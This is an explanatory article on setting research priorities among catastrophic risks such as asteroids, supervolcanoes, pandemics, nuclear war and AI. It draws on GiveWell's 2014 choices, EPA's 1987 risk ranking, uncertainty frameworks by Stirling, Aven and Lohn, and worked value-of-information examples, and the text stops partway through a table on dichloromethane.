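# Setting research priorities between well-understood and poorly understood catastrophic risks

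## The question and the terms it needs

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or end human civilisation worldwide. Commonly listed examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People know far more about some of these than about others. Astronomers have found and tracked most of the asteroids big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how it would happen and what would prevent it.

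Anyone with a limited research budget has to decide how poor understanding of a risk should affect its priority. It could be a reason to study the risk more, because there is more to find out, or a reason to hold back, because the money might go to speculation while risks with known remedies are underfunded.

### A funder's choice in 2014

The charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, faced this choice in June 2014, when they were deciding which catastrophic risks to fund work on together. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) compared the candidates.

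Natural risks came out low, and for asteroids the arithmetic is short. A 2010 report from the US National Research Council put the chance of an impact large enough for a "possible global catastrophe" at 1 in 700,000 per year, which is about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had since tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size and found none heading for Earth in the next few centuries. Only the untracked 7% still counted:

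100 × (1/700,000) × 0.07 = 1/100,000 per century.

Large volcanic eruptions looked more worrying, with a chance of up to 1% per century of one big enough to cause major crop failures, but nobody could predict or prevent them. GiveWell also argued that the natural background risk of extinction is probably well below 10% every 10,000 years, because at that rate humanity's chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The post acknowledged that this argument is weakened by the fact that only a species that survived could make it. The argument also provides no evidence that technologies a few decades old are safe.

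The shortlist included biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons), research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and, tentatively, AI. All three involved the potential for extreme harm, little philanthropic money, and a probability that was very hard to quantify but might reach 1% or more over 50 to 100 years.

Most academic AI researchers seemed not to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, so the available expert opinion weighed against funding work on AI risk. Alexander Berger, who wrote the post, said that he would normally defer to them, but he hesitated because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported the lack of concern. He thought paying for one could be valuable even if it concluded that most researchers were right. That conclusion, if well supported,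 would have let the funders drop the subject and spend elsewhere.

Berger guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two areas, and he was not confident that it belonged on the list. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, added a note saying that he found the cause more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that there were reasons, including expert opinion, to think that little useful preparation was possible yet, but he thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a fairly low probability of having any effect. He was unsure whether the field's inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now", but he guessed the latter. The two men had much the same facts but differed over how far high stakes can make up for a low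 chance of success.

In October 2014, Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* still listed AI as only a potential contender behind biosecurity and geoengineering. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference on AI, and an open letter followed. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* described the conference as "a major update" and AI as "highly important". The letter fell short of the assessment that Berger had wanted. It showed that many people with relevant expertise thought preparatory research was worth doing, but this was evidence of their opinion, not of the size of the risk. The same funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*), which shows how far its view has moved but not whether that view is correct.

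### Terms

Definitions of global catastrophic risk differ in how severe the event must be. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines it as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. GiveWell's 2014 threshold fell between these two, requiring an event bad enough to worsen the very long-term course of humanity. The risk researcher Seth Baum told the interviewers for Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) that some definitions would include the Second World War. The threshold determines which risks are compared. GiveWell excluded antibiotic resistance, though it is a serious public health problem, because humanity got by without antibiotics until about 1940.

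Mitigation means measures that make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Research about a risk is separate, although it may lead to mitigation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the policy research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, divides mitigation into measures that stop the event, break the chain that leads from event to harm, limit the harm, or speed the recovery. In its example of a solar storm that threatens electricity grids, engineers can break the chain by hardening equipment or installing controls that shut the grid down on warning. Stockpiles of high-voltage transformers limit the harm, and stores of food sustain people until the power returns.

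How to divide money between such measures and the research that informs them is a basic question for Barrett (2017), in *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk Information*, and it needs some vocabulary for uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more knowledge could reduce it. Randomness, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty, stays however much anyone learns. The asteroid survey is a clean case of reducing epistemic uncertainty: the estimated risk fell more than tenfold and not one rock changed course. (Readers who turn to Willis and colleagues should know that they use the two words the other way round, with "epistemic" for what nobody can know.)

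Deep uncertainty is a harder condition. On the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the right model of how the system works
- the probabilities to put into it
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Someone can be very unsure about a volcano and still have an agreed model and a wide range of probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, there may not even be an agreed model. Disagreement about values also matters for a research budget, because it may persist however much evidence researchers gather.

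Funders commonly compare causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* now defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem already attracts (the 2014 post used the reverse scale, "crowdedness"). Tractability is whether additional funding can contribute to significant progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt's later, quantitative version multiplies the three, and the units cancel to leave the good that one extra person or dollar would do.

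Tractability is the difficult criterion here, because a risk with no known remedy will look intractable and can score lower for being poorly understood. Yet research on the same risk may be quite tractable, if a few good studies could find out what would help. Coefficient Giving has shifted some weight from tractability to importance since its early years, because it found tractability difficult to assess over the medium term. That change favours poorly understood risks, but it also removes some of the protection against spending on problems where nothing works.

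### What "poorly understood" can mean

The phrase runs together three conditions that call for different responses.

People may not know how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be, or they may not know what would reduce the risk. Barrett treats these two gaps as separate targets for research, and in practice one can exist without the other, as the table below illustrates. Experts may also disagree, which is different from either kind of ignorance. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity science, similarly traces uncertainty either to a lack of information or to disagreement about what is known or even knowable.

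Disagreement about a risk is not a reliable measure of how poorly it is understood. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to above 80%, although the direct effects of the weapons are well understood. On AI in 2014, by contrast, most researchers seemed to agree with one another, but there was no rigorous public assessment behind the agreement. A reviewer who looked only for controversy would have missed this gap, which caught Berger's attention.

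Setting disagreement aside for a moment, the two kinds of ignorance give a simple grid.

| | Remedies fairly well understood | Remedies poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Risk fairly well understood | Large near-Earth asteroids: a tracked population, with early detection as the basis for deflection or evacuation | Supervolcanoes: a geological record of past eruptions, but no credible way to prevent one |
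| Risk poorly understood | Severe solar storms: known ways to protect a grid, but conflicting claims about the damage | Advanced AI: little evidence on likelihood, and no settled account of what would prevent a catastrophe |

The placings are relative, and each is open to objection. Willis and colleagues still describe deflecting an asteroid in space as experimental. They estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, but note that the geological record is incomplete and knowledge of the global effects is limited. In 2014 GiveWell found published frequencies for large eruptions that differed by several orders of magnitude. For AI, Willis and colleagues do list measures, such as human oversight of decisions in high-risk fields and the ability to roll a system back after a bad outcome. But their main entry for prevention is to develop "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems",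 which states the goal but not how to reach it. Under response and recovery they enter "not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain to plan for.

Solar storms are the most instructive of the four. One consultant told the 2014 investigators that a one-in-200-year storm could cause a "years-long global blackout". Other modelling of a similar storm suggested a blackout for about 10% of the US population, lasting between two weeks and two years. Protecting the grid is urgent if the consultant is right, but is one infrastructure project among many if the modelling is right. The engineering is much the same in both cases. A funder still needs to know how large the problem is, and a study of supervolcano remedies or AI safety techniques would not show how to find out.

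### Share of research and share of spending

A risk's share of the research budget and its share of all spending are different quantities, but people arguing about priorities often confuse them. Suppose a government has $100 million for two risks. It spends $80 million on the familiar one, with $78 million going to mitigation and $2 million to research. It spends the other $20 million on the obscure one, including $18 million on research. The obscure risk then gets 90% of the research money but 20% of the total. Someone who says that it "deserves more than the familiar one" could therefore be right if they mean research money but wrong if they mean total spending.

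GiveWell made a similar split between research and mitigation for solar storms. In its 2015 update, it planned to finish investigating the threat and said it might then fund research into the robustness of the power grid. It did not expect to fund any other work in the area, including mitigation, until it learned how much damage a severe storm could do.

Lead poisoning shows the reverse, although it is not a global catastrophic risk. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year by Coefficient Giving's count, and before 2024 it attracted only $10–15 million of philanthropic money annually. Good ways to prevent it already existed. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Some research was needed to find the turmeric problem, but prevention efforts mostly lacked money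 to do more of what worked.

The size of a problem can't determine what share of research it should receive. Coefficient Giving points out that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and receives about 100 times the research funding. A gap that wide is a good reason to look harder at tuberculosis, but the right ratio depends on what remains to be discovered about each disease and what people could do with those discoveries.

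### Who decides, and the case for each answer

Private funders, governments, and the reviewers who score research proposals for both all make these choices. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) notes that any given dollar can only be donated once. A foundation can commission a single study and wait for the results. Governments have wider duties. A 2022 US law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and the U.S. Code calls for a report to Congress every ten years. Governments also have to watch for measures that lower one risk but raise another. GCRI's example is nuclear power, which can reduce global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war. Reviewers usually have less choice than private funders or governments because they choose among the proposals submitted.

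One reason to give a poorly understood risk more research is the danger of studying only what is easy to measure. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that most of the existential risk in the coming century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities, and that a risk is not negligible merely because it is hard to quantify. Early research on such a risk can also cost little compared with the spending that depends on it. A first serious study could lead a funder to start spending a great deal on the risk or to stop spending on it altogether, whereas another survey of a well-understood risk will probably confirm what everyone expects.

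The case against favouring poorly understood risks is that how little people know about a risk doesn't show how much a study would teach them. Some of that ignorance may be permanent. Willis and colleagues hold that the true probability of nuclear war cannot be known. Thin evidence is also easy to misread. Carl Shulman, another researcher whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, noted that people who believe a risk is large are more likely to write about it, so published estimates for an obscure risk may be too high. Money spent on speculative research is also unavailable for remedies that already work.

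Both sides agree that a study is worth funding when a plausible result would change what somebody does, which decision analysts measure as the value of information. The two sides disagree about how often research into a poorly understood risk would meet that condition.

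## Rating how well each risk is understood

Before estimating what a study could change, a funder needs to record how well each risk is understood separately from how large it is judged to be. If a single score covers both, some scorers will raise it when evidence is thin and others will lower it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had this difficulty in 1987, when it first tried to compare all the problems it might work on.

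### EPA's ranking of 31 problems

EPA published the comparison as *Unfinished Business* (1987). *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes the method. About 75 managers and experts from across the agency worked for nine months in four groups, which covered cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. Each group ranked the same 31 problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. The groups relied mainly on judgement, though they had expected to rely mainly on data.

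The group for non-cancer health risks published, beside each rank, its confidence in that rank and the approximate share of the problem that came from the chemicals it had studied. Nine problems ranked high. For three of them (hazardous air pollutants, pesticide residues on food, and workers' exposure to chemicals), the share was under 3%. For pesticide residues, the group had studied three of perhaps 160 chemicals that might matter. Drinking water also ranked high, but with high confidence and at least 30% of the problem covered. Without this extra information, the results for pesticide residues and drinking water would have looked like the same kind of finding.

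Even so, uncertainty affected the ranks. The non-cancer group's policy was to leave a rank alone when the evidence was sketchy, but it lowered indoor radon and other radiation because it had doubts about the data. Hazardous air pollutants, pesticide residues, workers' exposure and consumer products came out as high or medium depending on how the group scaled up from the chemicals it had studied. It ranked all four high, partly because it had studied so little of each. EPA's cancer group had a projection that ozone depletion would cause an additional 10,000 deaths a year by 2100. It placed the problem in the second of five categories because the projection was so uncertain, and noted that the problem would rank higher if the estimates were correct.

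Weak evidence counted against radon and ozone depletion but in favour of pesticide residues. There are arguments for both treatments, but someone who saw only the ranks could not have told which one a problem had received.

The ranks did not match how the agency spent its money and effort. Indoor radon, ozone depletion and global warming posed relatively high risks but received little effort, while hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks received a lot of effort for medium or low risk. Congress's audit office, GAO, later drew attention to the same finding, that EPA's funding followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. Morgenstern cautioned that some risks were low because the agency had worked hard on them, so a low rank was not in itself a reason to cut a programme. He also explained that poorly understood problems have trouble competing inside an agency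 because established programmes build up monitoring data and engineering studies that help them justify more spending, whereas new programmes have little to show.

In 1989 the agency's new head, William Reilly, asked its Science Advisory Board to review the exercise. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers produced EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990). The committee thought the accuracy of the 1987 rankings mattered less than EPA having begun to compare risks. Its first recommendation was that EPA target the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. This meant considering remedies, which the 1987 groups had deliberately left out. A funder also needs a separate rating for how well each risk's remedies are understood.

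### Stirling's matrix and Aven's rating

A reader who sees "medium confidence" can tell that some knowledge is missing but not what kind. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, distinguishes between lacking a firm basis for the probabilities and being unable to define or agree on the possible outcomes. Each of these gaps can be present or absent, which gives four conditions.

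| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Under *risk*, an analyst can multiply probabilities by magnitudes and compare the results. Examples in Stirling's 2010 *Nature* article include road and airline safety and the epidemiology of familiar diseases.

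*Uncertainty* here means that people know what could happen but have no firm basis for saying how likely it is, a narrow sense that goes back to the economist Frank Knight. In such cases, Stirling recommends methods that don't force a single answer, such as working through separate scenarios or testing how far a conclusion depends on each assumption.

*Ambiguity* is a dispute about what the outcomes are or how much they matter, and it can continue after the event. People on different sides of the debate over genetically modified crops disagreed about what would count as harm: illness, damage to wildlife, the loss of small farms, or corporate control of seed. Two funders might agree on how many people a nuclear war would kill and still disagree about how much worse human extinction would be. More data on casualties would not settle that disagreement. Stirling suggests mapping how the ranking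 of options changes with each way of framing the question.

*Ignorance* covers surprises nobody has thought to look for. Ozone-destroying chemicals once seemed inert and harmless, and early warnings about them came from outside formal risk assessment. When ignorance dominates, Stirling gives more weight to whether a choice can be reversed and whether several approaches are under way at once.

Many statisticians would object that a probability is always available, since anyone can state the odds at which they would bet. Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but he denies that these yield a single objective figure. The objection still has some force for funders, because choosing one study over another means acting as if some set of odds were right. They can use a best guess and record how little supports it. Stirling also warns that the matrix does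 not sort risks objectively. Where people place a risk depends on how they regard the available knowledge, so two careful people may choose different boxes, and each should give reasons.

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, developed a more detailed checklist with his colleagues. They called it a rating of uncertainty at first and later a rating of the "strength of knowledge" behind an assessment. The assessor considers four things:

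- whether people understand the phenomena and have models that predict accurately
- whether the assumptions are reasonable
- whether there are enough reliable data
- whether experts broadly agree.

Knowledge is strong only if all four conditions hold. It is weak if any of them clearly fails, for example because the data are missing or the assumptions are drastic simplifications. It is moderate in the cases in between, such as a well-understood process with a crude model and some reliable data.

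The checklist makes assessors justify the grade with a reason that critics can dispute. But knowledge can be graded weak just because experts disagree, even if only one side has the data. Assessors should therefore record which condition failed as well as the final grade.

The evidence may not support more than about three grades. EPA's non-cancer group rated risks high, medium or low, and thought adjacent bands differed in risk by a factor of roughly 100 or more. The cancer group numbered its problems in order, and several members worried that readers would think the ranking was more accurate than it was. Officials face a further difficulty when they rate knowledge for a whole country. The Danish Emergency Management Agency ranks 14 threats to Danish society using the opinions of experts from 15 government agencies. Taarup (2025) argues for more debate about how well strength-of-knowledge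 ratings work in such national summaries. If the same experts estimate a threat and grade the knowledge behind their estimate, the grade is also an expert opinion and needs the same checking as the estimate.

### Belief and Plausibility

A grade of "weak" can accompany a probability, but it does not show how the evidence divides. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a way to quantify that division, drawing on Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence.

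Lohn starts with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. The question of whether the next roll will show a star has three reasonable answers.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence in favour. One face certainly has a star, so Belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two faces certainly have no star, but the other four might, so Plausibility is 4/6.
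- *Probability* is a best guess at the likelihood. One of the three known faces has a star, which suggests 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces that nobody has seen. Looking at those faces would close the gap and make all three answers the same number. This would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but the roll would be as random as before.

For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The three answers follow from these:

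Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn then shows that very different states of evidence could lead to the same 0.25 estimate for an AI catastrophe, a figure that came from a group of people concerned about the risk.

| Evidence [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
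| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the evidence in the top row has nothing left to find out. They know that the chance of catastrophe is one in four, and only luck determines whether it happens. An expert with the evidence in the bottom row knows almost nothing, and the little they know suggests odds of three to one against catastrophe. Both would put the probability of catastrophe at 25%.

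The difference matters for research because a little new evidence can change the bottom row's probability a lot. If a study turned 0.002 of the ignorance into evidence for catastrophe, the numbers would become [0.003, 0.003, 0.994], and the probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If the same amount became evidence against catastrophe, N would rise to 0.005 and the probability would fall to about 0.17. The top row has no ignorance to convert, so no study could change its probability in this way.

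A single probability can also hide what two sides disagree about. Lohn gives a hypothetical example of two experts whose probabilities are 0.001 and 0.25, a 250-fold difference. The sceptic's evidence is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the worried expert's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both give the same weight to the case for catastrophe, but the sceptic finds the case against it substantial and the worried expert hardly accepts it. Another paper arguing that catastrophe is possible would therefore not address their dispute. To learn whether a real dispute is like this, Lohn recommends asking experts for the usual probability and then for the strength of the evidence on each side.

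The method has serious limits, most of which Lohn acknowledges. The inputs are still opinions, and experts have had much less practice at giving them than at giving probabilities. The result can also depend heavily on how an analyst combines several experts. Take two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgement is pure ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is:

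1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32

with a Plausibility of 1. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety to the extent of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. An analyst using Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and Plausibility at 0.32. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so that both figures come to about 0.042. The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or of 0.32.

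Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Lohn suggests that high figures for AI may motivate more aggressive policy, but any claim that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility close to 1, including many foolish ones. A funder who ranked risks by Plausibility would put the least-studied ones at the top, whether or not anything supported them. The funder also couldn't tell from the amount of ignorance about a risk whether research could reduce that ignorance. Someone can turn the die over, but there may be no equivalent for a catastrophe that depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

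### RAND's assessment and four ratings

RAND's 2024 assessment, by Willis and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official comparison of catastrophic risks. Congress chose the subjects, which Pielke lists in *Global Existential Risks*: AI, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets. For each one, Willis and colleagues summarised what was known about its likelihood and consequences, the factors behind it and the main uncertainties, and judged whether the risk would change over the next decade. They gave estimates only where they thought it feasible. This avoided the main fault of a compulsory ranking, which requires a number even for a risk that nobody can estimate, where a blank would be more informative.

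They concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been growing in recent years and would probably keep growing over the coming decade, except for the risks from supervolcanoes and impacts from space. So researchers can sometimes judge whether a risk is growing or shrinking without being able to say how large it is, and a record of what is known should list a risk's direction and size separately.

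The table below gives Aven's grades for what people know about likelihood and outcomes, and the nearest box in Stirling's matrix. It covers four of the six risks, with pandemics split in two. The grades are judgements, and some are borderline.

| Risk | Likelihood | Outcomes | Nearest box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large near-Earth asteroids | Strong | Moderate | Risk |
| Supervolcanoes | Moderate, close to weak | Moderate | Between risk and uncertainty |
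| Natural pandemics | Moderate | Moderate | Between risk and uncertainty |
| Engineered pandemics | Weak | Weak | Ignorance |
| Nuclear war | Weak | Strong for direct effects, weak for global ones | Uncertainty |

The likelihood of a large asteroid impact gets a strong grade because astronomers have found most of the large asteroids and can calculate their orbits from well-tested physics. Knowledge of the outcomes is a grade lower. No large asteroid has hit Earth in recorded history, so nobody has been able to check the models of dust, cooling and lost harvests against a real case. The grade applies only to asteroids. Some comets come from so far away that astronomers might have little warning, so they would need their own row.

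Geologists understand the basic process behind supervolcanoes, but gaps in the eruption record and in knowledge of the global effects keep both grades below strong. Read strictly, Aven's checklist would lower the likelihood grade to weak because published estimates of eruption frequency vary widely. Moderate seems fairer because the estimates come from physical evidence of past eruptions, and more fieldwork could narrow their range.

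Natural pandemics have the most extensive historical record of the four. Historians and epidemiologists have estimated the death tolls from plague, cholera, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. However, a pandemic severe enough to endanger civilisation would be far worse than any in the modern part of that record, so estimates of its likelihood depend on extrapolation. The record offers little help in estimating the likelihood or consequences of an engineered pandemic, because the likelihood depends on what a few people might want and be able to do, and the consequences depend on a pathogen that may not exist yet.

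A single grade for nuclear war would be misleading, because some aspects are much better understood than others. Researchers have learned a great deal about blast, heat and radiation from the two bombed cities and many weapons tests. They know less about the effect on the climate, which depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and nobody can test that at full scale. They know even less about the likelihood of nuclear war, since estimates vary widely and the true figure may be unknowable. A funder should therefore grade specific questions separately, such as how badly crops would fail and how likely a war is.

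### How ratings go wrong

Experts can agree without having much evidence. Stirling sat on committees that set standards for toxic substances, and he describes members spending hours negotiating a single interpretation of data that supported several, which outsiders then saw as a consensus. In *Unfinished Business*, the non-cancer group reached most of its judgements unanimously but acknowledged that its conclusions represented "judgment and not verifiable fact".

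In Lohn's example, two experts hold similar views, [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If each has independent evidence, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 0.078 and reduces ignorance from 0.7 to about 0.5. If both have read the same articles, logarithmic pooling is more suitable. It gives a Belief of 0.052, between the two experts' figures, and leaves ignorance at 0.7. An assessor who mistakes one body of evidence for two will wrongly conclude that nearly a third of the ignorance has gone.

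Asking experts separately, before they meet, what their views are based on can reveal whether they rely on the same evidence. If they all cite the same few sources, their agreement adds little to those sources. Publishing individual views also helps. Stirling points to the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons, and still reaches decisions.

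A large literature can mislead in much the same way. Stirling compared 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy, a field with unusually mature methods. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A reviewer who read one study would have thought the question settled, and one who only counted papers, which measures effort rather than knowledge, might have rated the field strong. An assessor can spot this problem quickly by plotting the results on one chart. If studies of the same quantity differ by much more than the ranges they report, those ranges leave out most of the uncertainty, and the assessor should lower the grade until somebody can explain the spread.

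The hardest error to catch is giving a single grade to a category whose parts are understood to different degrees. Morgenstern gives the example of hazardous air pollutants. EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 of them, which posed a moderately high risk, but little or no data on hundreds or even thousands of others. The 30 might have been a small part of a much larger risk, or they might have been studied first because they were the most dangerous, and the data on them could not show which. Grading the whole category as "moderate knowledge" would have misdescribed both the few chemicals that were well understood and the rest, about which almost nothing was known.

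EPA's non-cancer group had two ways to detect when its evidence covered only part of a problem. It recorded how much of each problem the evidence covered, and it checked whether the problem's rank changed when it used different methods to extrapolate to the rest. Four ranks changed. The same checks are useful for the risks on Congress's list, where "severe pandemics" includes both natural outbreaks and the products of synthetic biology. Centuries of disease records could give that category a respectable rating, and someone reviewing a proposal on engineered pathogens might then conclude that the field already had good data.

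## Estimating what research on a risk is worth

A low grade shows a funder that knowledge is missing, but not how much that knowledge would be worth, which depends on what the funder would do without it. Around 1960, statisticians at Harvard Business School worked out how to estimate the value of a study before anyone runs it, to help managers decide whether to pay for a test before committing their money.

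Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, separated two tasks. In "terminal analysis", someone who already has a study's results chooses what to do. In "preposterior analysis", they decide whether to run the study at all. The second task takes four steps:

1. List the results the study could produce and the probability of each.
2. For each result, find the option that would then be best and its expected payoff.
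3. Average those payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its result.
4. Subtract the expected payoff of the best option without the study.

The remainder is the value of information. The study is worth running if this value exceeds what is given up to run it, so both amounts have to be in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to replace an old drug with a new one. If the director counts patients cured, the main loss from a longer trial is any reduction in cures among the patients who take part. For catastrophic risks, the unit can be the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. The amount given up for research is then the reduction that the same money would have achieved if spent on mitigation.

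The engineer Ronald Howard named the subject in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. He objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication does, because how much an uncertainty matters also depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

### A budget and two risks

Suppose a funder can spend its budget on either of two risks. Spending it on A, which is well understood, cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4 units. The measures against B, which is poorly understood, have a 0.1 probability of working. If they work, they cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 units, and otherwise they achieve nothing.

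| | B's measures work (0.1) | B's measures fail (0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fund B | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Find out, then choose | 20 | 4 | 5.6 |

Without research, the funder should choose A. With perfect information, it would switch to B in the one case in ten where B is better, and the average would rise from 4 to 5.6 units. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 1.6 units.

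To turn this into money, let the research take a fraction *f* of the budget and assume that the remainder buys a proportionate reduction in risk. The funder breaks even when

(1 − *f*) × 5.6 = 4, so *f* = 0.29.

It could spend up to 29% of its budget on finding out whether B's measures work, even though B is the worse choice on present evidence. (Diminishing returns, which the next section covers, would alter the percentage.)

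Now suppose that B's measures have a two-thirds chance of cutting the risk by 3 units and otherwise do nothing, which keeps the average at 2. Perfect information is then worth nothing, because A is better whether or not B's measures work. This is true even though, by Shannon's measure, the funder would learn about twice as much from it as in the first version (0.92 bits against 0.47).

The value also depends on how much A cuts the risk. If A cut it by 2 units, the same as B's average, perfect information would be worth 1.8 units. If A cut it by 10, the value would fall to 1, and at 20 it would reach zero. Research on a poorly understood risk is therefore worth most to a funder who is nearly indifferent between the two risks, and it is worth little if the funder already has an excellent use for its money.

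An obscure risk's large potential matters less here than it might seem, though enthusiasts sometimes argue that it is enough to make research worthwhile. If B's measures had a 0.001 probability of cutting the risk by 2,000 units, the average would still be 2, and perfect information would be worth just under 2 units instead of 1.6. A more extreme best case cannot push that value above 2 unless the average also rises, so anyone who claims a higher value has to argue that B is better on average than the funder thinks.

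### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies sometimes give wrong results. As errors become more likely, the value of a study can fall to zero well before its results become useless as evidence. The table compares two studies of whether B's measures work.

| | Stronger study | Weaker study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if the measures work | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a positive result if they fail | 10% | 30% |
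| Overall chance of a positive result | 17% | 32% |
| Chance that the measures work, given a positive result | 47% | 16% |
| Expected reduction from B, given a positive result | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Best choice after a positive result | B | A |
| Value of the study | 0.92 | 0 |

For the stronger study, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Of that, 0.08 comes from cases where B's measures work, so a positive result raises their chance of working to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. The funder would then choose B. After a negative result, it would choose A, as it would have done anyway. The average over both results is

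0.17 × 9.4 + 0.83 × 4 = 4.92,

which is 0.92 better than funding A without a study.

A positive result from the weaker study raises the chance that B's measures work from 10% to 16%. But B is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 20%, because 20% of 20 units is 4. Neither result would change the decision, so the study is worth nothing to the funder.

A reviewer could make the same check on a real proposal by working out how strong the evidence would have to be to change the funder's choice, and whether the study could produce evidence that strong. In this example, a positive result has to be at least 2.25 times as likely when the measures work as when they fail. The ratio is 8 for the stronger study and 1.7 for the weaker one. If two weak studies have independent errors and both give positive results, the chance that B's measures work rises to 24% and the funder should switch. The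 pair is worth only 0.08 units, though, so a researcher who defends a weak pilot as the start of a series should be able to show that the whole series is worth its cost.

The stronger study would leave the funder's choice unchanged 83% of the time. The value of studying obscure risks comes from the few studies that affect a funder's spending, so finding later that most had not affected it would be weak evidence of waste.

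### Choosing which quantity to study

A risk usually involves several unknown quantities. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) lists four factors that determine how much studying one of them is worth. *Uncertainty* is how little people know about the quantity now. *Informativeness* is how much of that uncertainty the available research could remove. *Promise* combines the chance that the result would change the decision with the gain if it did. *Relevance* is how much the decision depends on this quantity compared with the others.

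Their example is dichloromethane, a solvent that producers once used to decaffeinate coffee. A regulator must either permit the solvent or ban it. If the regulator bans it, producers will use a substitute. The cancer risk from the solvent is the product of three numbers: how much coffee people drink, how much solvent is in the coffee, and how potent a carcinogen the solvent is. The expected lifetime risk is 21 in a million for the solvent and 8.3 in a million for the substitute, so without further research the regulator should ban the solvent. The table gives the value of research on each number, measured as the expected reduction in cancers per million coffee drinkers.

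| Quantity | Perfect information | A realistic study |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | 6.4 | 0.0065 |
| Concentration in coffee | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Coffee consumption | 0.16 | 0.10 |

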